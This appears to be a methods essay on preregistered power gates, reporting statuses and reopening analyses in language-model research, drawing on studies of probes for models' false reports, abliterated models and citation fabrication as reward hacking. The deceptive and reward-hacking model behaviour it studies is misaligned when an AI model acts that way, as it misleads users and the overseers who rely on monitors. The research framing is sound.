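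For the transcript team, a probe that distinguishes Python from JavaScript with an AUROC of 0.99 would confirm that the files load and the code runs, but not that 12 cases are enough to detect an AUROC of 0.70. A better control would have an AUROC of about 0.70 and use the same group sizes. The team would have to repeat it many times, because a single success or failure could be luck.

### A gate decided on data that the study later discards

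In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) studied language models whose weights had been edited to stop them refusing requests. The models read the same evidence about Polish companies and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall. The first phase covered 20 large companies. A second phase, with 40 medium-sized ones, would go ahead only if at least one of three main measures showed an effect.

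The gate first passed on data that included a faulty run. One edited model came with an outdated input template that inserted stray brackets and symbols into its instructions. Fafuła discarded the whole run, repeated it with the correct template, and rechecked the gate. In the new data, the edited model predicted rises 14.3 percentage points more often than the original model, a larger effect than before, so the gate still passed.

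A gate that tests for an effect instead of power is not outcome-blind. A power gate can also go wrong if the team discards cases after passing it, because too few may remain. The team can recalculate the gate with the remaining cases, but it must do so before computing the effect, because afterward its decision would no longer be blind.

The team should therefore check its files and prompts before running the gate, and record which files the verdict was based on. It should also say in advance what it will do if a recheck fails. Fafuła's clean data supported the original decision, but the registered plan had no rule for what to do if they hadn't.

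Another threshold in the same study was set without piloting the quantity it applied to. Fafuła registered a test for answers given with confidence of 0.45 or lower, but at most 0.2% of any model's answers fell in that range. Raising the limit to 0.60 gave more answers to analyse, but Fafuła chose it after seeing the data and labelled the results exploratory.

### Rules that the code does not follow

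A team can write a sound rule and then program it incorrectly. *Nothing Breaks* (2026), a study of encryption software, had a rule to stop if the result of its automated check ever differed from the known answer. The script left out cases that the check had marked as impossible to judge, so it reported that the rule had not been triggered and continued the run when it should have stopped. The researchers followed the written rule, discarded the run and registered a corrected version.

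Zhu and Zhang had to discard 618 requests for a similar reason. Their plan required at least two hours between batches, but the scheduling check couldn't parse a new format for batch names and allowed a gap of under 11 minutes. They rewrote the check to reject anything it couldn't parse. A gate should likewise stop the analysis if a count is missing or a file is unreadable.

A rule can also omit a possible outcome. The original plan in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of internal states in merged models, had no rule for a stable effect in the opposite direction. The researchers added one for later experiments and left the earlier verdict unchanged. A team can look for such gaps by running its script on invented results of every kind, including missing results, and checking each verdict against the written rule.

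### How a team could game a gate

Someone who wants to run a weak study can get it through the gate by claiming to care only about large effects. The transcript team could pass its gate by raising the smallest effect of interest from 0.70 to 0.75 and citing an earlier paper's larger estimate as the reason, even if it would also publish a separation of 0.65. The study would then appear adequately powered to readers when it wasn't.

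Someone who would rather not know the answer can make a study fail the gate by setting the smallest effect of interest very low. Suppose a company's researchers don't want to find out whether its model internally distinguishes false reports from honest ones. They could argue that the matter is so serious that even an AUROC of 0.55 would be important. Detecting that would take about 520 transcripts in each group. If they had only 200 honest reports, no number of false ones would be enough, so the gate would stop the study.

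Researchers could also keep the threshold at 0.70 but require 95% power at a 1% error rate. A study with 18 false claims passes the ordinary gate, but it fails under these stricter settings because its smallest detectable AUROC rises to 0.80. Both choices can look like scientific caution.

Choosing the measure after seeing the results can also bias the conclusion. Zhu and Zhang's 100 repeated rankings were identical 78% of the time, named the same best solution 95% of the time, and agreed on 98.6% of all pairwise comparisons. Someone who chose among these measures afterwards could call the model unstable or almost perfectly stable. Zhu and Zhang had chosen exact agreement in advance, and they recommend that the measure match the claim. For example, a study that uses only the top-ranked solution doesn't need the whole ranking to be stable.

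None of these preprints shows signs of deliberate gaming, but an overly strict gate would be hard to spot because it leaves no result to question. The best protection is to tie the threshold to a decision, such as how many false reports a monitor must catch. The threshold could also be set by someone with no stake in the result. If the team publishes the group sizes and the MDE, readers who disagree with the threshold can apply their own.

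### Testing a gate before freezing it

Zhu and Zhang propose testing a gate on simulated data before registering it. A sound instrument should pass at least 90% of the time, and a degraded one at most 10%. For a power gate, the procedure could be:

1. Run a small pilot that measures noise without revealing the effect.
2. Describe one situation in which the study would clearly have enough power and another in which it clearly wouldn't.
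3. Simulate each situation thousands of times, including the pilot, and run the gate's actual code on the results.
4. Count how often the gate passes in each situation.
5. Freeze the gate if it meets both limits. Otherwise, change the pilot or the rule and test again, still without looking at the effect.

Suppose the transcript team can collect 40 pairs, each with a false claim and a matching honest report, and wants to detect an average difference of 0.5 along a fixed direction. The MDE is 2.80 × σ/√40, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences, so the gate passes if the pilot's estimate of σ is at most 1.13.

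For the sound case, the team sets the true σ to 0.8, which gives the study 98% power. For the degraded case, it sets σ to 1.6, which gives 51% power. If the differences are normally distributed, the gate passes this often:

| Pairs in the pilot | Passes with σ = 0.8 | Passes with σ = 1.6 | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 26% | No |
| 10 | 96% | 12% | No |
| 12 | 97% | 9% | Yes |
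| 20 | 99% | 4% | Yes |

With a pilot of five pairs, the gate lets through about a quarter of the inadequate studies. A stricter limit on σ could reduce this to 10%, but then only 63% of the sound studies would pass. The team needs a pilot of at least 12 pairs.

The result depends on which two situations the team chooses. If the true σ is exactly 1.13, the limit, even a pilot of 20 pairs passes only slightly more than half the time. A team could make any gate look good by comparing an excellent study with a hopeless one, so it should register both situations and explain why they are realistic. The limits of 90% and 10% are conventions, like 80% power.

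If a gate depends only on group sizes, it always gives the same result, so the team should simulate the planned test instead. With Asjad's five pairs, no simulated result would have been significant, however large the effect.

The same approach would have shown that Zhu and Zhang's replay gate was too strict. Even a model that repeated its exact ranking 88% of the time, like the best of the four providers, would reach 99 matches out of 100 only about four times in 100,000 if the requests were independent. The grokking study's checkpoint gate would have failed the test because it was too lenient. It passes any configuration with enough saved networks, even if the planned test has no power.

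### Mistakes that the test shares with the gate

A simulation can miss an error if it uses the same faulty code as the study. Before comparing two networks, the grokking researchers had to rearrange the units of one to match the other, which shouldn't change what the network computes. Their code moved the connection weights but not the biases, a separate set of numbers in each layer, so the rearranged network no longer computed the same function.

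The positive control missed the error because it used the same faulty code to scramble a network and then restore it. The errors cancelled, giving a perfect overlap of 1.000000. Comparing the network's outputs before and after the rearrangement would have revealed the problem.

Checking code against independent answers is safer. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how networks represent data, tested its measurement code on artificial data with known answers before using real data. The code passed four of six checks. It narrowly failed one, with 0.9978 against a required 0.999, and in the other its error reached 0.057, almost three times the permitted 0.02. Such checks also need realistic tolerances and a rule for what happens if only some of them pass.

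Asjad's study had an error that neither its registration nor a rerun would have caught. The study was meant to test whether a language model relies on the links between different uses of the same variable, but the code renamed each variable consistently, so every link survived. A full draft had already reported a result based on this when an outside reader's comments led to the error being found. In the corrected version, which replaced each occurrence separately, only 28% of the links survived, about as many as expected by chance. Asjad now recommends budgeting for an outside reader as deliberately as for a rerun. The best time for an outside reader to check a gate is before registration, while the team can still change the rule.

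## How is a stopped analysis reported, and when may it be reopened?

A team that stops at a failed gate has no finding and may leave the question out of its paper. Readers then can't tell how many questions the team asked. Suppose a team registers 20 independent comparisons on one archive, 15 fail their gates, and one of the other five is significant at the 5% level. If no real differences exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 23% with five tests and 64% with 20. The 23% figure applies here, because a comparison that nobody computed can't produce a false positive. But a reader who sees 20 registered comparisons and one published result doesn't know whether the team stopped the others or ran them and dropped them. The team can make this clear by listing every registered comparison with its status, as Pinto did in an appendix of experiments he didn't run.

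### Five statuses

| Status | What the team did | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Not run | Never reached the gate, for example because money ran out | Nothing about the effect, or about whether the data could have shown it |
| Not evaluable | Applied the gate, which failed, and computed no effect | These data can't answer the question to the registered standard. The effect may be large, small or absent |
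| Inconclusive | Computed the effect, and the interval includes both no effect and the smallest effect of interest | Both remain plausible |
| Null with adequate power | Passed the gate, and the interval includes no effect but excludes the smallest effect of interest | An effect large enough to matter is unlikely, but a smaller one may exist |
| Detected | Passed the gate, and the interval excludes no effect | The groups probably differ, but the estimate may be too large, and an exploratory finding needs a test on fresh data |

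A study can pass its gate and still be inconclusive. With 18 false claims and 200 honest reports, the transcript team would pass, and its 95% interval would extend about 0.14 on either side of the estimated AUROC. An estimate of 0.60 would give an interval from 0.46 to 0.74, which includes both chance (0.50) and the team's threshold of 0.70, so the result would be inconclusive. An estimate of 0.52 would give an interval from 0.38 to 0.66, which excludes the threshold, so the result would be a null with adequate power.

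Checking the confidence interval is stricter than checking significance alone. If the true AUROC were 0.70, the team would get a non-significant result about one time in five, but the interval would exclude 0.70 only about one time in 40. The remaining non-significant results would be inconclusive.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* registered a hypothesis about commercial models but collected no data on them, so the preprint calls that hypothesis "untested rather than unsupported". A robustness check did have data, but they barely constrained one odds ratio, which was estimated at 9.1 with an interval from below 0.001 to above a billion. The preprint therefore warns against reading the large p-value as a sign that the effect vanished.

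### What the report should contain

A report of a failed power gate needs seven things:

- **The registered rule and its timestamp.** Readers need the exact wording and a date from a third party.
- **The threshold and the reason for it.** The team should name the decision that the threshold serves.
- **The sample obtained.** This means the counts after exclusions, and how many separate tasks or templates the examples come from.
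- **The minimum detectable effect (MDE) reached.** The team should give the formula or simulation and its assumptions.
- **Everything the team saw before the stop.** This includes pilots, plots and results from related analyses.
- **A statement that nobody computed the effect.** If somebody did, the report should give the result.
- **The sample that would pass.** This tells other researchers how much data to collect or contribute.

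The easiest thing to leave out of a report is what evidence the team had already seen. The citation preprint has a good format for including it, a table that lists the 14 amendments in the order the author recorded them. The last column gives the evidence available at the time of each amendment, from "no generations collected" for the first to a null result for the thirteenth.

For the study of 12 false claims and 200 honest reports, the whole report could fit in one paragraph:

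> On 4 May we registered, with a public timestamp, that we would train the probe at layer 16 only if the data could detect an AUROC of 0.70 with 80% power at a two-sided 5% level. We chose 0.70 because a weaker separation would not have justified patching experiments. After exclusions we had 12 false claims and 200 honest reports, each from a different coding task. The smallest AUROC these can detect with that power is about 0.74, calculated from the standard error at chance, so the gate failed. We had read and labelled every transcript and checked that the activation files loaded, but nobody had compared the two groups' activations. We trained no probe and computed no measure of separation, and we report the question as not evaluable with these data. With 200 honest reports, 18 false claims would be enough to pass the gate. We have deposited the labelled transcripts and activations.

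It would be misleading to report a stopped analysis as "We found no separation between false claims and honest reports," because that describes a null result and the team never looked for a separation. A reader would take it as weak evidence that the groups are alike, and a literature reviewer might count it as a negative study. "We lacked the power to detect the separation" is also misleading, because it assumes that a separation exists.

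### Keeping the labels separate from the story

Readers can't tell from an analysis's outcome how the researchers planned it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* reports both in a table of about 70 analyses. One column records whether each analysis was preregistered, had a reading rule written before its result was known, was exploratory, or was a pilot. Another gives the outcome, including results that missed their criteria.

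The outcome labels allow for results that are neither yes nor no. One test asked whether a model carries an intermediate result forward through a prompt. Merin, the sole author, replaced the model's internal states at five positions with those from another problem. The outcome would be "held" if the answer changed to the other problem's in at least 10% of pairs, and "not held" if the upper confidence limit was below 2%. The rate was about 8%, so the outcome was "unclear". If the positive control had failed, the outcome would have been "unscorable".

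Labels sometimes need to be weakened later. In two experiments on the model Ouro-1.4B, the registered rule labeled an intermediate value "not used". Further tests on small models showed that the rule's comparison could miss values a model does use. The results table keeps the registered label, but the text now describes the question as unresolved.

*Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies a four-way rule to methods that update a language model after training. A result passes if its whole uncertainty range meets the threshold, fails if none of the range does, and is inconclusive if the range crosses the threshold. If the measurement is missing or invalid, the result is recorded as undefined, never as zero. For example, one editing method damaged unrelated answers by 4.64 percentage points, which is within the tolerance of 5, but the result was inconclusive because the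 range ran from 3.08 to 6.42.

Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, a method that must meet several requirements fails overall if it fails any one of them. If nothing failed but a required measurement is missing, the overall result is undefined. If nothing failed and every measurement exists, but at least one is inconclusive, the overall result is inconclusive. Averaging would let a strong result on one requirement hide a missing measurement on another. "Undefined" covers both "not run" and "not evaluable", so a team that uses the rule should also record which applies. Zhao and colleagues fixed their protocols before seeing the outcomes they name, but didn't preregister them publicly.

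They also describe a check that permits a stronger conclusion than a failed power gate. Suppose two update schedules put the model through exactly the same updates before it answers most questions. Their average scores can then differ only because of the remaining questions. If scores range from a to b, and s is the share of questions with different update histories, the difference Δ satisfies

$$|\Delta| \le (b-a)\,s$$

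In one comparison, the histories differed for one question out of 1,954, so accuracy could differ by at most 0.05 percentage points. A team looking for a one-point difference could stop there and rule it out without scoring any answers. This conclusion holds only if the recorded histories include every way the schedules can affect the score.

Researchers must also decide how to treat one attractive number in a failed study. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, Panossian (2026) tested whether two models write more similar programs when a theory is given as explicit instructions instead of prose. Before the random assignment, Panossian sealed the criteria and the wording of permitted claims. To count as supported, each of the two hypotheses had to pass 27 criteria under each of two analysis methods. Only 19 of the 108 checks passed, and Panossian's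 verdict on both hypotheses was "not supported".

One measure did improve. Under one method, the improvement was significant even after correction for 20 tests, but under the other it was about a tenth as large and fell short of the required size. Panossian reports both figures under the negative verdict. The effect appeared for only one of the two hypotheses, but the paper doesn't test whether the effect differs between them, because the plan included no such comparison. A team can protect itself similarly by registering a sentence for each of the five statuses before running the gate.

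Panossian also had to explain a misleading label. The software had marked one dataset "invalid" because three runs were repeated after a check of stored timestamp files timed out, but the data were complete and passed every integrity check. A table in the paper therefore lists the software's marker, the state of the data and the scientific verdict separately.

### Collecting more data after a failed gate

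The transcript team may reopen its study by collecting more transcripts until the gate passes. The eventual test keeps its 5% false-positive rate because the team decides when to stop by counting false claims. If the team instead ran the probe after every batch and stopped at the first significant result, the rate would rise to about 14% with five equal batches and 25% with 20.

Early results can mislead. The citation preprint tested whether its automated judge had drifted differently under different prompts. The test gave p = 0.04 partway through the judging and p = 0.12 with all the data.

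Some further rules keep a reopened study honest:

- **Keep the original gate.** The team could pass by lowering the required power to 60%, but it would be choosing a standard it knows it can meet. It should register the new gate separately and report both verdicts.
- **Collect both groups together.** If the team adds six new false claims but keeps only the old honest reports, a probe could separate the groups by differences between the old and new tasks.
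- **Set a limit.** If the team reaches its limit on time or money and still has too few false claims, the question stays not evaluable.
- **Repeat the gate on the combined data before computing the effect.** The new transcripts may be noisier or come from fewer tasks.

When a gate fails because of the instrument or the model, more data may not help. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a model intended as a positive control solved 78% of its problems, just under the required 80%. Merin dropped a second candidate after a pilot and used a third. The statistic under test was frozen by then, and the status table lists both failures, so readers can see that the successful control was not the first choice. Panossian's study was a restart after the instrument failed in an earlier version. Nobody had seen the outcomes yet, so Panossian could correct the design and seal a new plan.

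### Three more models after a null

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* reopened data collection after the result was known. One test asked whether post-training raises citation fabrication most on obscure questions, where real sources exist but are hard to remember. The other asked whether requesting citations raises fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models. The registered power of these tests, 97.5% and 95.5%, was calculated for 23 models from six families.

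The author ran only 12 models from three families because of limited computing power, and didn't record the change. The test on obscure questions then gave a null result, with an odds ratio of 1.09 per stage of post-training (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21).

The author rechecked the registered list, noticed that some models were missing, and reran the registered simulation with the 12 that had run and the originally assumed effect. Power was 73% for both tests, below the registered 80%. The null result in one test was therefore uninformative, but the low power hardly mattered for the test of citation requests, which had already detected a very large effect.

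Further simulations suggested that three more models from the registered list would raise the power to 91%. Before generating any new answers, the author committed to a rule:

- Collect those three models and no others.
- Judge whether the data are sufficient by power, without consulting the estimate.
- Change no hypothesis, measure or statistical model.
- Report the result either way, and don't reopen collection again.

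The 91% power estimate was too high because the simulation had counted one base model twice. The author fixed this before anyone judged the new models' citations, and the corrected power was 83%. That figure comes from only 200 simulations, so its interval runs from 77% to 88% and includes values that would fail the gate. Under the strictest correction for multiple tests, the power was only 69%.

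With 15 models, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), also a null result. The preprint presents this as evidence against the predicted pattern, with a caveat about the stricter correction. The interval is stronger support for that reading than the power figure, because it rules out all but very small increases in the odds.

Testing again after a null result raises the false-positive rate. If the first test had been significant, the author would have had little reason to add models, so the hypothesis effectively got two chances. Assuming the first 12 models carry about 80% of the information in all 15, testing at the 5% level both times gives a false-positive rate of about 7%. Requiring roughly p < 0.035 each time would have kept it at 5%. The second result was also null, so there was no false positive here, but a significant result would have needed the correction, and readers would have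 had good reason to doubt it.

The rule stopped the author from choosing models that favoured the hypothesis, but the author rechecked the list after seeing a disappointing result. Researchers tend to look harder for mistakes in that situation, and nobody can know whether the author would have rechecked the list after a positive result. The preprint therefore keeps the 12-model analysis as the registered result and reports the 15-model analysis beside it.

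Adding the models also changed a result the author wasn't trying to fix. Among the first 12 models, a request for citations reduced fabrication in base models by 8.3 percentage points. Among all 15, the reduction was only 1.8 points, because the request raised fabrication in the one new base model from 47.8% to 71.7%. A team that adds data to fix one test should rerun and report all its tests.

### Running the frozen analysis on the next model

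If an archive can't grow, or somebody has already seen the effect, a team can test its analysis on a model released later. A 2026 proposal recommends this for research that uses language models to generate or label data. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it with a list of eligible future models. They run the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released after registration. They can't adjust the prompts or settings to suit that model, because nobody has access to it when they register the plan.

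The researchers checked how often a manipulated result would survive a change of model, using two tasks with known answers, 20 models from four providers, and 11 combinations of prompts, settings and analysis. When a combination had produced a false result on one model, moving to the next model would have blocked it in about 73% of cases. In a registered test of the proposal, seven combinations gave false results on the earlier model, and only one of them still did so on the first eligible model released afterwards. The protocol therefore blocks most manipulation, but some manipulated results still appear on the new model.

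These tests concerned model outputs, so a study of activations needs extra rules. The next model must have downloadable weights. It may have a different number of layers, so the team has to register a rule such as "the layer halfway through the network" instead of a layer number.

Switching to a new model doesn't solve the problem of low power, so the team has to apply its gate again. At the archive's rate of false claims, the team would need about 320 transcripts to expect 18 false claims. If the new model makes false claims half as often, the team would need about 640. The result would also describe only the new model. If the new model's activations don't separate false claims from honest reports, the old model's still might, and the question about the original 12 transcripts remains not evaluable.
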